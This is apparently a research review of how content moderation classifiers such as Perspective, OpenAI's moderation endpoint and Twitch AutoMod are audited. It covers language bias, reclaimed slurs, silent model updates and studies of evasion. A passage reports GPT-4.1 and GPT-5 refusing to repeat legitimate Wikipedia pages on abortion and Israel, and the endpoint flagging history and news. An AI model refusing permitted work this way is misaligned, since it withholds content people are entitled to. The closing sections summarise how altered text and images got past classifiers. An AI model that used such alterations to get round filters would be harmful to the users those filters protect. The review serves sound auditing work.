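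Translating Italian tweets into English barely changed their scores, which suggests that translation software does not soften insults much. The team also translated Italian tweets into German and English and got similar results. German summaries of Wikipedia articles, which contain few insults in any language, also scored higher than English ones.

A median of 0.132 is far too low to trigger a flag. The bias mattered at the top of the scale, where a threshold of 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English translation. Nogara and colleagues also report that the gap between the two versions grew with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9. That high correlation is largely to be expected, because most of the English scores were close to zero, which made the gap nearly equal to the German score.

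The cause is still unknown. A few exact scores kept recurring and made up more than 10% of the German results, which suggests a fault in the model. The team found that neither umlauts nor particular words explained it. Researchers who used Perspective to compare countries may have mistaken this fault for a real difference. Nogara and colleagues mention a study by Hoseini and colleagues, who found German Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones. The scores in the German study of antisemitism may also be too high, although its comparisons between German posts still hold if the fault affected them all equally.

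Under-moderation can also result from a change of language. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word followed by "let it go!" at 0.10. With the English equivalent of the word, the score was 0.97. The example shows that abuse could escape detection when people mixed Hindi and English, as is common on Indian social media, but not how Perspective handled text entirely in Hindi. Perspective also scored some harmless text too high, giving 0.74 to "You are a Tamilian!" and 0.17 to "You are a Californian!"

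Ghosh and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, searched 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines for words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets, rather than starting with a list of words they already suspected. They then put each noun or name into 33 template sentences in place of "person" and grouped the words by how much each one changed the score.

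Finally, 25 people in each country rated how offensive a selection of the words were. In India, one group of words, which included "muslim", "hindu" and "feminist", raised Perspective's scores for mild sentences. Indian raters found this group no more offensive than a group that hardly affected the scores. They found country-specific insults such as "presstitute", a term of abuse for journalists, more offensive than Perspective's scores implied. In Nigeria the pattern was less clear, and raters considered some of the words that raised the scores of mild sentences offensive.

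Both studies tested Perspective, so omni-moderation may not have the same faults. OpenAI's claim of improvement in 40 languages includes no error rates, so it doesn't show whether omni-moderation has them. Researchers could repeat the German test on omni-moderation at little cost, since the endpoint is free. Human translators would make the result more convincing, particularly for slang.

### Would it help to know the speaker?

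Boicel (2024), in *Using LLMs to Moderate Content*, asks how a moderation API could enforce a policy on reclaimed terms when it has "no idea" which side the writer is on. This is a fair objection for a short post that contains little besides a slur, but it doesn't apply to most of the other errors in this section. A reader doesn't need to know who wrote a post to see that it is about cigarettes, that a reply rejects an antisemitic claim, or that a German sentence means the same as its English translation.

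Information about the conversation is also different from information about the person. A website already has the article and the earlier comments, and could send them with each request. This context would help most with replies and quotations, but Perspective's models don't use it.

A study by Sap and colleagues suggests that the speaker's identity affects whether people judge a text offensive. They asked paid workers whether tweets could be offensive to anyone. For tweets in African-American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes" when workers saw only the text. The share fell to 33.1% when they also saw which dialect the tweet was probably in, and to 30.1% when they saw that its author was probably Black. The instructions for workers who got this extra information also said that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so the information about the author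 may not account for the whole drop.

The community annotators of reclaimed slurs also changed their judgments when they imagined a different author, especially for the n-word. But even when they assumed the author belonged to the group, their agreement on what to report was only 0.17 to 0.20. Knowing who the author is therefore changes many judgments, but annotators still disagree. Similarly, in Chance and Chang's audit, models told to assume an author from the group still made many mistakes. Newer models might use this information better, but an audit would have trouble measuring the improvement with such disputed labels.

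### The cost in privacy

To use an author's identity, a website has to ask for it or infer it, and inference is unreliable. Sap and colleagues detected African-American English with a program whose results had a correlation of only 0.21 with whether authors described themselves as African American. Many Black people do not write in the dialect, and some people of other races do. A moderation system that relied on such guesses would treat Black users who write in standard English as outsiders to the group.

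Accurate guesses could be worse, because a system that reliably worked out who is gay would create a record that an employer, a hostile government or a thief could misuse. The site would also have to share part of that record with the API's provider. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities to improve hate speech detection because, they argue, it supports surveillance. The benefit looks too small to justify the risk, since annotators disagreed even when they could suppose they knew the author's group.

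Asking users to declare their identity avoids the guessing but creates other problems. Gay users who are not out would face stricter moderation than those who are. Outsiders could also lie to get permission to use slurs. Gligorić and colleagues warn about a similar risk, that some people disguise hate as counterspeech.

Setting the rules for a whole forum is less intrusive. A discussion group for Black users could choose a higher threshold for the n-word without telling the provider anything about individual members, though membership itself may reveal something. This wouldn't help people who post the same words on a large public platform. Some platforms let each reader choose what to filter, but Chance and colleagues cite a study in which a participant objected to an on-off switch for the n-word because it would also affect Black users' reclaimed uses of the word.

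### Whose judgment should count

The usual remedy for biased labels is to recruit raters from the group a slur targets. Ordinary raters miss things that people with the right background would notice. Mihaljević and Steffen found a text in Jigsaw's public training data that called its targets "occultist blood suckers" and blamed "zionists" for trying to start a world war. The 54 crowd workers who labelled it gave it an average toxicity of only 0.33.

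Members of the targeted group also have more at stake. They suffer the abuse when a system misses a hateful slur, and they lose their posts when it flags a friendly one. Outsiders mostly face neither risk, which is a good reason to give their opinions less weight.

But members of the same group can disagree. One trans person whom Chance and colleagues interviewed did not reclaim the f-word and saw it as belonging to gay men who are not trans. Another interviewee wondered whether removing a post to protect one person would be worth the harm to others who use the word. The study had only 21 annotators, all from AI networks. Chance and colleagues don't claim that these annotators represent their communities, but a larger and more varied group would be unlikely to agree more.

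Researchers can account for disagreement among annotators by reporting how they split and giving separate results for texts on which nearly all agreed. If eight of nine women consider a post harmless and a system flags it, the system is very probably wrong. If they split five to four, the test can't show that either decision is wrong, and the site has to choose which error it would rather risk.

Chance and Chang suggest that platforms automate only the categories where meaning does not depend on the speaker, and send the rest to human reviewers. Reviewers can read the whole conversation, which an API usually can't. They would still need rules for posts that members of the group disagree about, and Chance and Chang recommend involving the communities in writing those rules.

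## Scoring the same texts again years later

An audit describes a moderation API as it was on the day of the test. When a provider retrains its model without telling users, the change is called a silent update. Researchers can measure the effect of these updates by resubmitting texts that a service scored years earlier. The texts haven't changed, so any large difference in the scores must come from the service.

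### One dataset, scored in 2020 and 2023

The best evidence comes from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that Gehman and colleagues released in 2020 to test how readily language models produce toxic text. They took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and split each one into a prompt and a continuation. In the usual test, a language model writes its own continuations of the prompts. Researchers then score these with Perspective and count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

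*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) compares the published scores, which date from before September 2020, with the scores Perspective gave the original sentences when they were resubmitted in February 2023.

| | Published scores | February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
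| Full sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. The published figure is 49%, which doesn't match the paper's own counts. About 10,000 prompts dropped below the threshold, and only 232 rose above it. The other attributes also shifted, threat and severe toxicity the most.

### Why newer methods looked better than they were

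Researchers who invent a way to make language models less toxic usually compare it with earlier methods, and copying the earlier results takes less work than producing them again. Suppose that in 2020 a model using method A writes 1,000 continuations, and Perspective scores 200 of them above 0.5. In 2023 another team tests method B, and Perspective scores 130 of its 1,000 continuations above 0.5. The team copies the 200 from the older paper and reports that B produces 35% less toxic text than A.

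But Perspective has become more lenient in the meantime. If the team had resubmitted A's continuations, only 120 would have scored above 0.5, and B would have come out slightly worse than A. These numbers are invented, but copying old results does favour the newer method as long as updates lower scores overall.

A real case is UDDIA, a 2022 method whose inventors took their comparison figures from a 2021 paper. UDDIA's published result was 33.2%, the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged across prompts. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same continuations a few months later and got 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change. When every method was rescored at the same time, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others than it had at publication, and an older method, DAPT, looked better.

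Old labels on the prompts cause a second error. Researchers report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and many use the 2020 labels to divide them. By 2023, Perspective scored nearly half of the "toxic" group as non-toxic. Milder prompts probably lead to milder continuations, so keeping them in the group makes a model look safer on toxic prompts than it is. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well as the continuations, the models' measured toxicity rose, especially for toxic prompts.

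The team also rescored results from HELM, a public benchmark that had been adding language models for about six months. The comparison ranked 37 models by the share of their continuations scored as toxic, with the least toxic model first. Rescoring changed this share for only 13 models but caused 24 changes in the ranking, because a model's rank can shift when another model's share changes. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd.

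Its toxic share had fallen only from 10.7% to 9.0%. The model in 34th place after rescoring had 10.1%, so models eleven places apart differed by about one continuation in a hundred. Rankings this close would be fragile even if Perspective had never changed. The least toxic models barely moved. Several of them came from Cohere, the company where Pozzobon and colleagues worked.

Silent updates can also mislead researchers who study online discussion. If they score comments month by month, an update that lowers scores will look like an improvement in people's behaviour. They can avoid this by storing the comments and scoring them all at the end, if the service still exists.

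Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and rescore every text in a comparison. For benchmarks that keep growing, they suggest resubmitting a fixed control set whenever a new model is added, and rescoring all the older models' outputs if the control scores have changed.

### What the updates corrected

Many of the changes were improvements. The published score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" was 0.87, and in 2023 it was 0.01. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The words "black" and "white" were common among the prompts that lost their toxic label, as one would expect if Jigsaw's work since 2017 had reduced the bias against identity terms.

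Perspective had also become better at recognizing unusual swear words, but this didn't always make its scores more accurate. The score for "They have made assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60, although the sentence insults nobody.

These examples had some of the largest changes in the dataset, so they don't show how many of the 10,000 newly non-toxic prompts were corrections. To find out, someone would have to label a random sample of those prompts by hand.

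Jigsaw therefore had a good reason to update the model. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues accept that a classifier needs retraining as slurs and coded language change, but they object that Jigsaw gave its models no public version numbers, published no list of changes and offered no way to call an earlier model. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all. Keeping dated versions available for a time would have let researchers finish their studies on the old model while news sites switched to the corrected one immediately, though Jigsaw would have had to run several models at once.

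### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Updates to Perspective matter because researchers often used it as a measuring instrument. Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases and sorted the 241 papers they found by how each used the service.

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing Perspective as a classifier | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussion | 50 |
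| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

The findings of 140 of these papers (the middle three rows) depend on Perspective's scores being right. The true number is probably higher, since the team could not obtain the full text of 57 candidate papers and found 12 more relevant papers outside its main search.

Combining the uses in the second and fourth rows is risky. In an interview with Tech Brew (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman described protecting generative models as a new use for a tool created to help people moderate. Developers can use Perspective before training to score a large collection of text and delete whatever it flags, and after training to score the model's output. Hartmann and colleagues cite papers from Google and DeepMind that describe filtering with Perspective, and one from Cohere on a similar process.

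Suppose Perspective wrongly gives high scores to friendly posts by gay users. The filter deletes many of them from the training data, so the model learns little about how gay people talk among themselves and rarely writes that way. When developers then grade the model's output with Perspective, they see few high scores and conclude that the filter worked. The reverse error is just as hard to detect, because implicit hate that Perspective scores low stays in the training data and the model learns to write similar text, which also scores low.

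This is circular evaluation, in which researchers use the same tool to shape a system and to judge the result. Some researchers created the same problem by using Perspective's scores as labels to train new toxicity classifiers, then testing those classifiers against Perspective. A classifier that copied Perspective's mistakes would score better than one that corrected them.

The mechanism is convincing, but nobody has measured its overall effect. Hartmann and colleagues say they based their argument on a review of the literature, not an experiment. A direct test would train two models that differ only in the filter and have people, including members of the groups whose posts the filter removed, judge the output of both.

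### What researchers can still recheck

Once Perspective closes, researchers won't be able to follow the advice to rescore every text in a comparison. They also won't be able to add a new language model to an old ranking, because no tool will score its continuations on the same scale.

To limit the loss, Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, two of which duplicate others. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Each record includes the time of the query, which stands in for a version number, and scores for the six main attributes. Most of the 4% of texts that Perspective failed to score were in languages it does not support, such as Turkish and Finnish.

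The archive contains identifiers instead of the texts, for privacy and licensing reasons, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts may no longer be available. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can compare scores for those sentences from 2020, 2023 and 2026. For most of the other datasets, it records only how Perspective behaved in its last year.

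The archive can also help researchers who need to continue a long-running study with a different classifier. They could run the new classifier on archived texts and work out how its scores relate to Perspective's. The conversion would hold only for similar texts, and choosing the classifier that agrees best with Perspective would carry forward Perspective's errors. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using the archive only for historical comparison and relying on human labels for new work where possible.

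Researchers who already have access can still add to this record. At Perspective's standard limit of one query a second, someone who started on 5 December 2026 could score a little over two million texts before the service closes. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for access and for higher limits in February, so new researchers can no longer get access.

Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions for each language, the rater instructions and its remaining data on score distributions. They also suggest that Jigsaw fund a successor or hand the project to a group that could maintain it, as Meta did when it transferred its testing platform Dynabench to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. Jigsaw does not appear to have replied publicly. In its earlier closure notice, it ruled out direct help with migration and mentioned other tools that Perspective inspired. Releasing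 the models could raise questions about ownership and the customer messages used in training, but neither is a strong reason to withhold the rater instructions, part of which Jigsaw has already published.

### What a fixed version of OpenAI's model guarantees

The OpenAI Moderation endpoint is the most obvious replacement, since it is free and already widely used. Hartmann and colleagues warn that switching to it would create the same kind of dependence as Perspective did. They say that its categories are fixed and that OpenAI can change the model while keeping the same name, omni-moderation-latest.

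OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page also lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which customers can request by name, so the second part of that criticism is too strong. OpenAI says dated versions keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent. At present, "latest" points to this version, so both names should give the same results. But OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, so a study that uses "latest" could switch to a new version halfway through without any change to its code. Researchers should therefore use the dated name and report it.

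A dated version is still temporary. The previous model also had a named version, text-moderation-007, and an alias ending in "stable". OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would retire them all, and they stopped working six months later.

OpenAI now promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require faster action. In November 2026, omni-moderation was not on its list of planned retirements. The remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, the model on which OpenAI built omni-moderation, were listed to close on 14 January 2027. Omni-moderation won't necessarily close too, but researchers planning a study of several years shouldn't count on it staying available.

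Outsiders also have to trust that the dated version stays the same, though they can check by resubmitting a control set of comments, as Pozzobon and colleagues suggest for benchmarks. At the free tier's limit of 250 requests a minute, resubmitting 1,000 short comments takes about four minutes. The set should include many comments that score near the threshold, where a small change in the model is most likely to change a decision.

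### Checking every week

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) did this kind of monitoring with longer texts: 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, most from a list of subjects that the Pew Research Center studies. It used a fixed version of each page, so later edits could not affect the results. Its system, AI Watchman, sent the pages to OpenAI's endpoint every week in the summer of 2025. Every two weeks it also asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model to repeat each page, and recorded refusals.

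The endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages, mostly for violence, including descriptions of police dramas and an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. Dai and colleagues consider this too broad a notion of violence, but some of these flags fit OpenAI's published definition, which covers any content that "depicts death, violence, or physical injury". A customer who deleted every flagged text would still lose a good deal of history and news.

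Dai and colleagues report that the endpoint's behaviour stayed constant between OpenAI's public updates, which is the best outside evidence that its version names can be trusted. But one of their tables lists 92 pages that the endpoint flagged on some dates and not on others, and they don't explain the discrepancy. The table may include results from the older text-only model, which they also ran on the pages. If so, the 92 pages would show a difference between two models, not an unannounced update.

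The language models did change without notice. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion that it had previously repeated. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was passing a law on abortion medication at the time, but they have no evidence of a connection.

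Language models can also answer the same request differently each time, so one new refusal is weak evidence of a change. When the team sent GPT-4.1 a page on anti-abortion movements 100 times, the model refused 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. At that rate, a single check would miss the refusal one time in four. From these repeated runs, the team concluded that refusals of abortion pages had probably increased.

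Dai and colleagues estimate that running the three language models once a week would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, and that repeating the runs enough to calculate margins of error could multiply this by a hundred. Monitoring the free moderation endpoint costs almost nothing.

### Models that researchers can keep

The surest protection against silent updates and closures is a model that researchers can download and store, because anyone with a saved copy can repeat a measurement years later. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective is Detoxify, from the company Unitary.

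But Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. According to its documentation, it treats swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author" and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. It was also trained on the data that Jigsaw released for its three Kaggle contests, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Detoxify would therefore be a weak check on a model whose training data was filtered with Perspective, since the two tools probably share many errors.

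Newer open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, take a written policy along with the text and classify whether the text breaks it. A researcher can define hate speech in the policy instead of accepting a provider's definition. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works this way and also outputs its reasoning. Llama Guard also accepts some instructions. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes another such model, a 9-billion-parameter one that can run on a single graphics card.

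CoPE's developers wanted it to apply the policy rather than a general sense of what is offensive. They wrote strict and lenient policies on the same subject and labelled the same texts under each, so a text could break one policy and comply with another. A model that ignored the policy would get many of these examples wrong.

CoPE scored an F1 of 0.91 on its makers' own hate speech test, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama Guard 3. Its lead almost disappeared on Ethos, a test set from other researchers, where CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 0.84 and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.83. CoPE's F1 for harassment was only 0.73. The test didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, so the results don't show which of the two policy models is more accurate.

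The internal results also come from favourable conditions. Software built on GPT-4 labelled most of the texts, and people reviewed mainly those that received different labels under two wordings of the same policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested only English, and they kept rewriting each policy until the two wordings gave nearly the same labels. This is a sensible way to write clear rules, but it leaves out disputes that no rule settles, such as those over reclaimed slurs.

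Results can also drift in a new way when a model uses a written policy. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite studies in which small changes to a prompt's wording changed a model's decisions, and others in which equally accurate classifiers disagreed because of minor training choices. Two teams could download the same model, define hate speech slightly differently and get results that can't be compared. Hartmann and colleagues observe that researchers track prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models.

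Researchers can fix that problem themselves, which they could never do with Perspective. They can publish the exact model file, policy and settings, and test them together on a sample that people have labelled. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier both allows exact repetition and comes with a clear statement of what it measures, but they don't discuss CoPE or gpt-oss-safeguard. Either model, used with a published policy, could come close to meeting both conditions. Researchers would still need the labelled sample to check how accurately it measures hate speech in a particular study.

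Website operators have less need for a scale that never changes. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, recommends replacing Perspective with a general language model. That is reasonable for a forum whose moderators can see and correct the model's mistakes.

### Ten requirements for a replacement

Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to build and run their own tool, and propose ten requirements for it. Five are technical. Every result should identify a fixed version of the tool, and the documentation should state what the tool measures and where it stops being valid. The tool should accept information about the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and its scores should reflect how much people agree about a text. Its makers should report accuracy separately for each language. The other five requirements concern governance: independence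 from companies and from the systems being tested, open models and training data, a definition of toxicity developed with the affected communities, continuous outside audits with published corrections, and funding from several institutions.

Version numbers and separate results for each language take little effort to provide, and existing projects show that they work. The research group EleutherAI, for example, maintains widely used software for testing language models and gives each test a version number that goes up when a change would affect results. The requirement for context is harder to justify in full because, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge, information about speakers puts their privacy at risk.

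Funding is the other obstacle, because a toxicity classifier needs new labels and tests as language changes, and research grants usually end long before that work does. Hartmann and colleagues call on three academic associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding, which could also take over tools that companies retire, but they don't estimate the cost.

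## Tests inside live products, and what is known about evasion

Most of the studies so far sent texts straight to a classifier and recorded its scores. On a real website, the owner also sets thresholds, a list of banned words may block a message before it reaches a classifier, and moderators may reverse the result. A test inside the product measures the combined effect of all these, so it comes closer to what users experience, but researchers often see only whether a message appeared, not its score or which part of the system stopped it.

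### Hateful messages in closed Twitch channels

Twitch is a live video site where viewers comment in a chat beside the stream. Its AutoMod tool uses machine learning to hold suspect messages until the streamer or a moderator allows or denies them. Streamers choose which kinds of content it looks for and how strictly, from 0 (off) to 4. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* describes tests from December 2024 and January 2025, so Twitch may have changed the tool since.

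The team chose Twitch partly because researchers can open a channel that nobody else watches. One bot posted messages there, a second read the chat as a viewer would, and a third received AutoMod's notices, which give a reason for each held message. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the team created about 30 accounts. The next section discusses the ethics of doing this.

The test used more than 107,000 comments from four collections, with AutoMod's four discrimination filters at their strictest setting. Two of the collections, SBIC and ToxiGen, also appeared in the comparison of five APIs. The other two are the Implicit Hate Corpus, which contains tweets from hate communities and their followers, and DynaHate, which contains sentences people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers.

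| Collection | Hateful messages let through | Acceptable messages stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 81% | 9% |
| DynaHate | 59% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 93% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 94% | 3% |
| All four | 78% | 16% |

On DynaHate, Twitch stopped 41% of the hateful messages and 41% of the acceptable ones, which is no better than chance. The ToxiGen figures are less certain than they look, because the team labeled those sentences with a classifier rather than human readers. Some of the SBIC posts may also have been crude rather than discriminatory. But when the team sorted the hateful SBIC posts by type of discrimination and switched on only the matching filter, Twitch still stopped no more than 32% of any type.

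Streamers could do little about this by changing the settings. Twitch blocked 5.3% of the hate in the Implicit Hate Corpus at the mildest active level and 6.4% at the strictest.

Some messages never reached the chat or AutoMod's queue. Most contained slurs, and the team suspects that Twitch removes them with a site-wide word list before AutoMod checks them. A test of the classifier alone would have missed these removals. The team reports that the list removed 54.8% of the messages attacking people for their sexuality, sex or gender. Since Twitch stopped only 17.5% of those messages in total, 54.8% is more likely the share of stopped messages that the list removed.

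The list doesn't protect all groups equally. When the filter for race and religion was off, the list accounted for 37% of the hate against Black people that Twitch stopped, compared with 9% of the hate against Muslims and 6% of the hate against Jews. The n-word was the most common term in the removed messages.

To test how much Twitch relied on slurs to detect offensive posts, the team took 110 offensive SBIC posts that contained no slurs and that Twitch had let through, and replaced the ordinary name of the group with a slur. Twitch then blocked all 110. The slurs made the posts worse, so blocking them was right, but the originals were already offensive. The word list may have caught some of the altered posts before they reached AutoMod's classifier, so the result is better evidence about Twitch's whole system than about the classifier.

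Twitch's rules allow some sensitive words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering or affectionate way. To test whether AutoMod follows this rule, the team had GPT-4o write harmless sentences around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of the sentences at its middle setting and 98.5% at its strictest. One was "All LGBTQ people should live freely".

These rates don't apply to ordinary chat, because the team picked phrases that were likely to cause trouble. On SBIC, Twitch stopped only 9% of acceptable posts. Moderators can also release a held message, although a joke about something on screen loses most of its relevance after five minutes.

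The team also tested whether the surrounding conversation affects what AutoMod blocks. AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when they were posted alone, and the same 35 when they were mixed with 100 harmless ones. This suggests that AutoMod filters each message separately, but the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones and would not have changed their meaning. A better test would use replies that are hateful only in light of an earlier message.

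The team gave seven open language models Twitch's guidelines and 10,000 messages, half of them hateful. The models caught between 72% and 86% of the hateful messages, compared with 24% for AutoMod, but they also flagged more acceptable ones. The F1 score of the model that caught the most hate implies that it wrongly flagged about a third of the acceptable messages, roughly twice AutoMod's rate. A large model may also be too slow or expensive for live chat, which needs decisions almost instantly.

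### Television scripts and ChatGPT

Chatbots also have moderation built around them. In late 2023, ChatGPT marked some text with an orange warning and hid other text behind a red notice. Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, studied how this would affect people who wanted help writing television scripts. They imitated ChatGPT's moderation through OpenAI's API instead of testing inside the app. The moderation model they used is no longer available.

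The team collected 3,309 synopses from IMDb and Wikipedia, covering 1,392 first-season episodes of 100 popular shows. They replaced most of the characters' names to make it harder for the models to recall the real episodes. GPT-3.5 then wrote two scripts from each synopsis, and GPT-4 wrote one. OpenAI's endpoint flagged 18.6% of the GPT-3.5 scripts, 17.2% of the GPT-4 scripts and 69.1% of 81 real scripts from the same shows.

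The real scripts averaged 11,728 words, compared with 576 for generated scripts in a pilot test. This difference in length alone could explain the gap in flag rates. If every 576 words had an independent 18.6% chance of a flag, about 98% of scripts as long as the real ones would contain at least one flagged passage. The number of results implies that the team submitted each script whole. According to Hartmann and colleagues, OpenAI recommended pieces of about 2,000 characters for the best performance, so the full scripts were unusual inputs.

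Violence was the main reason for the flags. The endpoint flagged half of the real scripts rated TV-PG, a US rating for programmes that may be unsuitable for younger children. Like the violence flags on Wikipedia pages, many of these flags were probably correct by OpenAI's own definition, though hiding a script because of one would be a mistake. The API doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have hidden the script or only added a warning, so the data don't establish Mahomed and colleagues' conclusion that ChatGPT would block much of popular television.

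From nearly 270,000 results, the study's team worked out that OpenAI's threshold was about 0.62 for violence, 0.42 for harassment and only about 0.01 for instructions on self-harm. A researcher who applied 0.5 to every category would have disagreed with many of OpenAI's flags. The team ran each generated script 20 times because the endpoint gave slightly different scores when they resubmitted identical text. This variation means that a small change in one score is not good evidence of a silent update.

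Flagging sensitive but legitimate content could matter more in therapy, where clients may need to talk about self-harm or abuse. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran real therapy sessions through OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma to see how much these systems would flag.

### Do apps moderate more strictly than APIs?

Testing through an API is a good substitute for testing an app only if the two behave alike. In October 2025, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements and questions to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini through each chatbot's API and website, and compared the answers (*Dual Standards*, 2026). They did not test OpenAI's moderation endpoint.

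They conclude that the websites were consistently stricter, but the human ratings hardly support this. The table shows in how many of the 100 pairs each judge considered one answer more restricted than the other. Two of the paper's authors made the human judgments together.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
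| Human raters | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Across both chatbots, the human raters found the website stricter nine times and the API stricter five times, a split that chance could easily produce. The language models' ratings showed larger differences but agreed poorly with the human ratings, with a kappa between 0.04 and 0.24. A separate classifier labelled 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated, compared with 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, it labelled 78% of website answers and 89% of API answers as moderated.

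The study also had no harmless questions for comparison. It collected only one answer per question from each interface, so some of the differences between the website and the API might also have appeared between two visits to the same website.

ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were longer through the API. So even though the claim about strictness remains unproven, Lipphardt and colleagues are right to recommend that researchers report which interface they used.

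### What studies of evasion have found

The tests so far used content that nobody had altered to get past the service. Evasion means altering harmful content so that a classifier no longer flags it but people still understand it. The first report of evasion on Perspective appeared in February 2017, the month the service opened to the public. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* showed that altering a toxic phrase could lower its score. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues found in *All You Need is "Love"* (2018) that simple edits could get hateful text past automatic detectors.

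For *NoisyHate*, Ye and Le (2023) collected disguised words that real users had written on social platforms and found that these still evaded Perspective. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that Perspective had not improved significantly since the 2017 study, though Jigsaw's own tests of its newer model had shown some progress. In the Twitch audit, AutoMod blocked all 50 sensitive phrases in their original form but as few as 4% after some alterations.

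Image moderation can also be evaded. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026), in *Old Tricks, New Models*, tested omni-moderation, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch on 1,000 pornographic images. Applying a fixed alteration got between 0.8% and 44% of flagged images past the service that had flagged them, depending on the service and the alteration.

### What an evasion rate measures

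Alecci and colleagues calculate the rate as follows:

evasion rate = items flagged before the alteration that pass after it / items flagged before the alteration

Amazon's service originally flagged 962 of the 1,000 images. After the most effective fixed alteration, about 423 of those, or 44%, passed. Google's service had the lowest pass rate, at about 8 of 985 flagged images.

The evasion rate leaves out harmful items that the service missed before they were altered. Suppose one service flags 900 of 1,000 harmful images, and an alteration gets 90 of those 900 through. Another service flags only 100, and the alteration gets 5 of those through. The second service has the lower evasion rate (5%, compared with 10% for the first), but it lets through 905 altered images while the first lets through only 190, assuming that the images missed at first still pass. An evasion rate is therefore useful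 only alongside the ordinary miss rate.

The result also depends on what counts as a flag. Amazon and Google don't return a yes or no for images, so the team counted any warning label from Amazon and a rating of "likely" or "very likely" from Google. Different rules could change the comparison. A very low rate may also partly reflect borderline images whose scores would have changed without any alteration. Resubmitting the original images would show how many.

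The rate also doesn't measure how often evasion happens in practice, because the researchers altered every image and most people who post harmful content may not bother. Suppose users post 10,000 images that a service would normally flag, and an alteration works 44% of the time. If users alter 1% of the images, 44 altered images get through, and if they alter 20%, 880 do. The studies above did not measure what share of images users alter. A determined user could also try several alterations and succeed more often than the test suggests, though user reports or a check on the account could still catch an image that passed.

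Hartmann and colleagues coded the errors of five services and found that spelling variation explained at most 3% of the hate that each one missed, while implicit hate explained far more. This gives only a rough idea of how much evasion matters in text, since some disguised group names fell under a separate code for unfamiliar or indirect names. The texts also came from research collections, and the share could be higher on a site whose users know their posts are filtered.

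### Defences and their limits

One defence against disguised words is a model that reads characters or bytes, as Jigsaw's multilingual model for Perspective does, though this doesn't help much with veiled insults that are spelled correctly. Lees and colleagues, who built the model, describe the work against disguised words as "ongoing".

A classifier that catches more disguised language can also harm people who disguise their words for good reasons. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which studied posts from TikTok and Bluesky, points out that vulnerable users sometimes use coded language to protect themselves. Coded wording is therefore a reason to look more closely at a post, but not enough to justify removing it.

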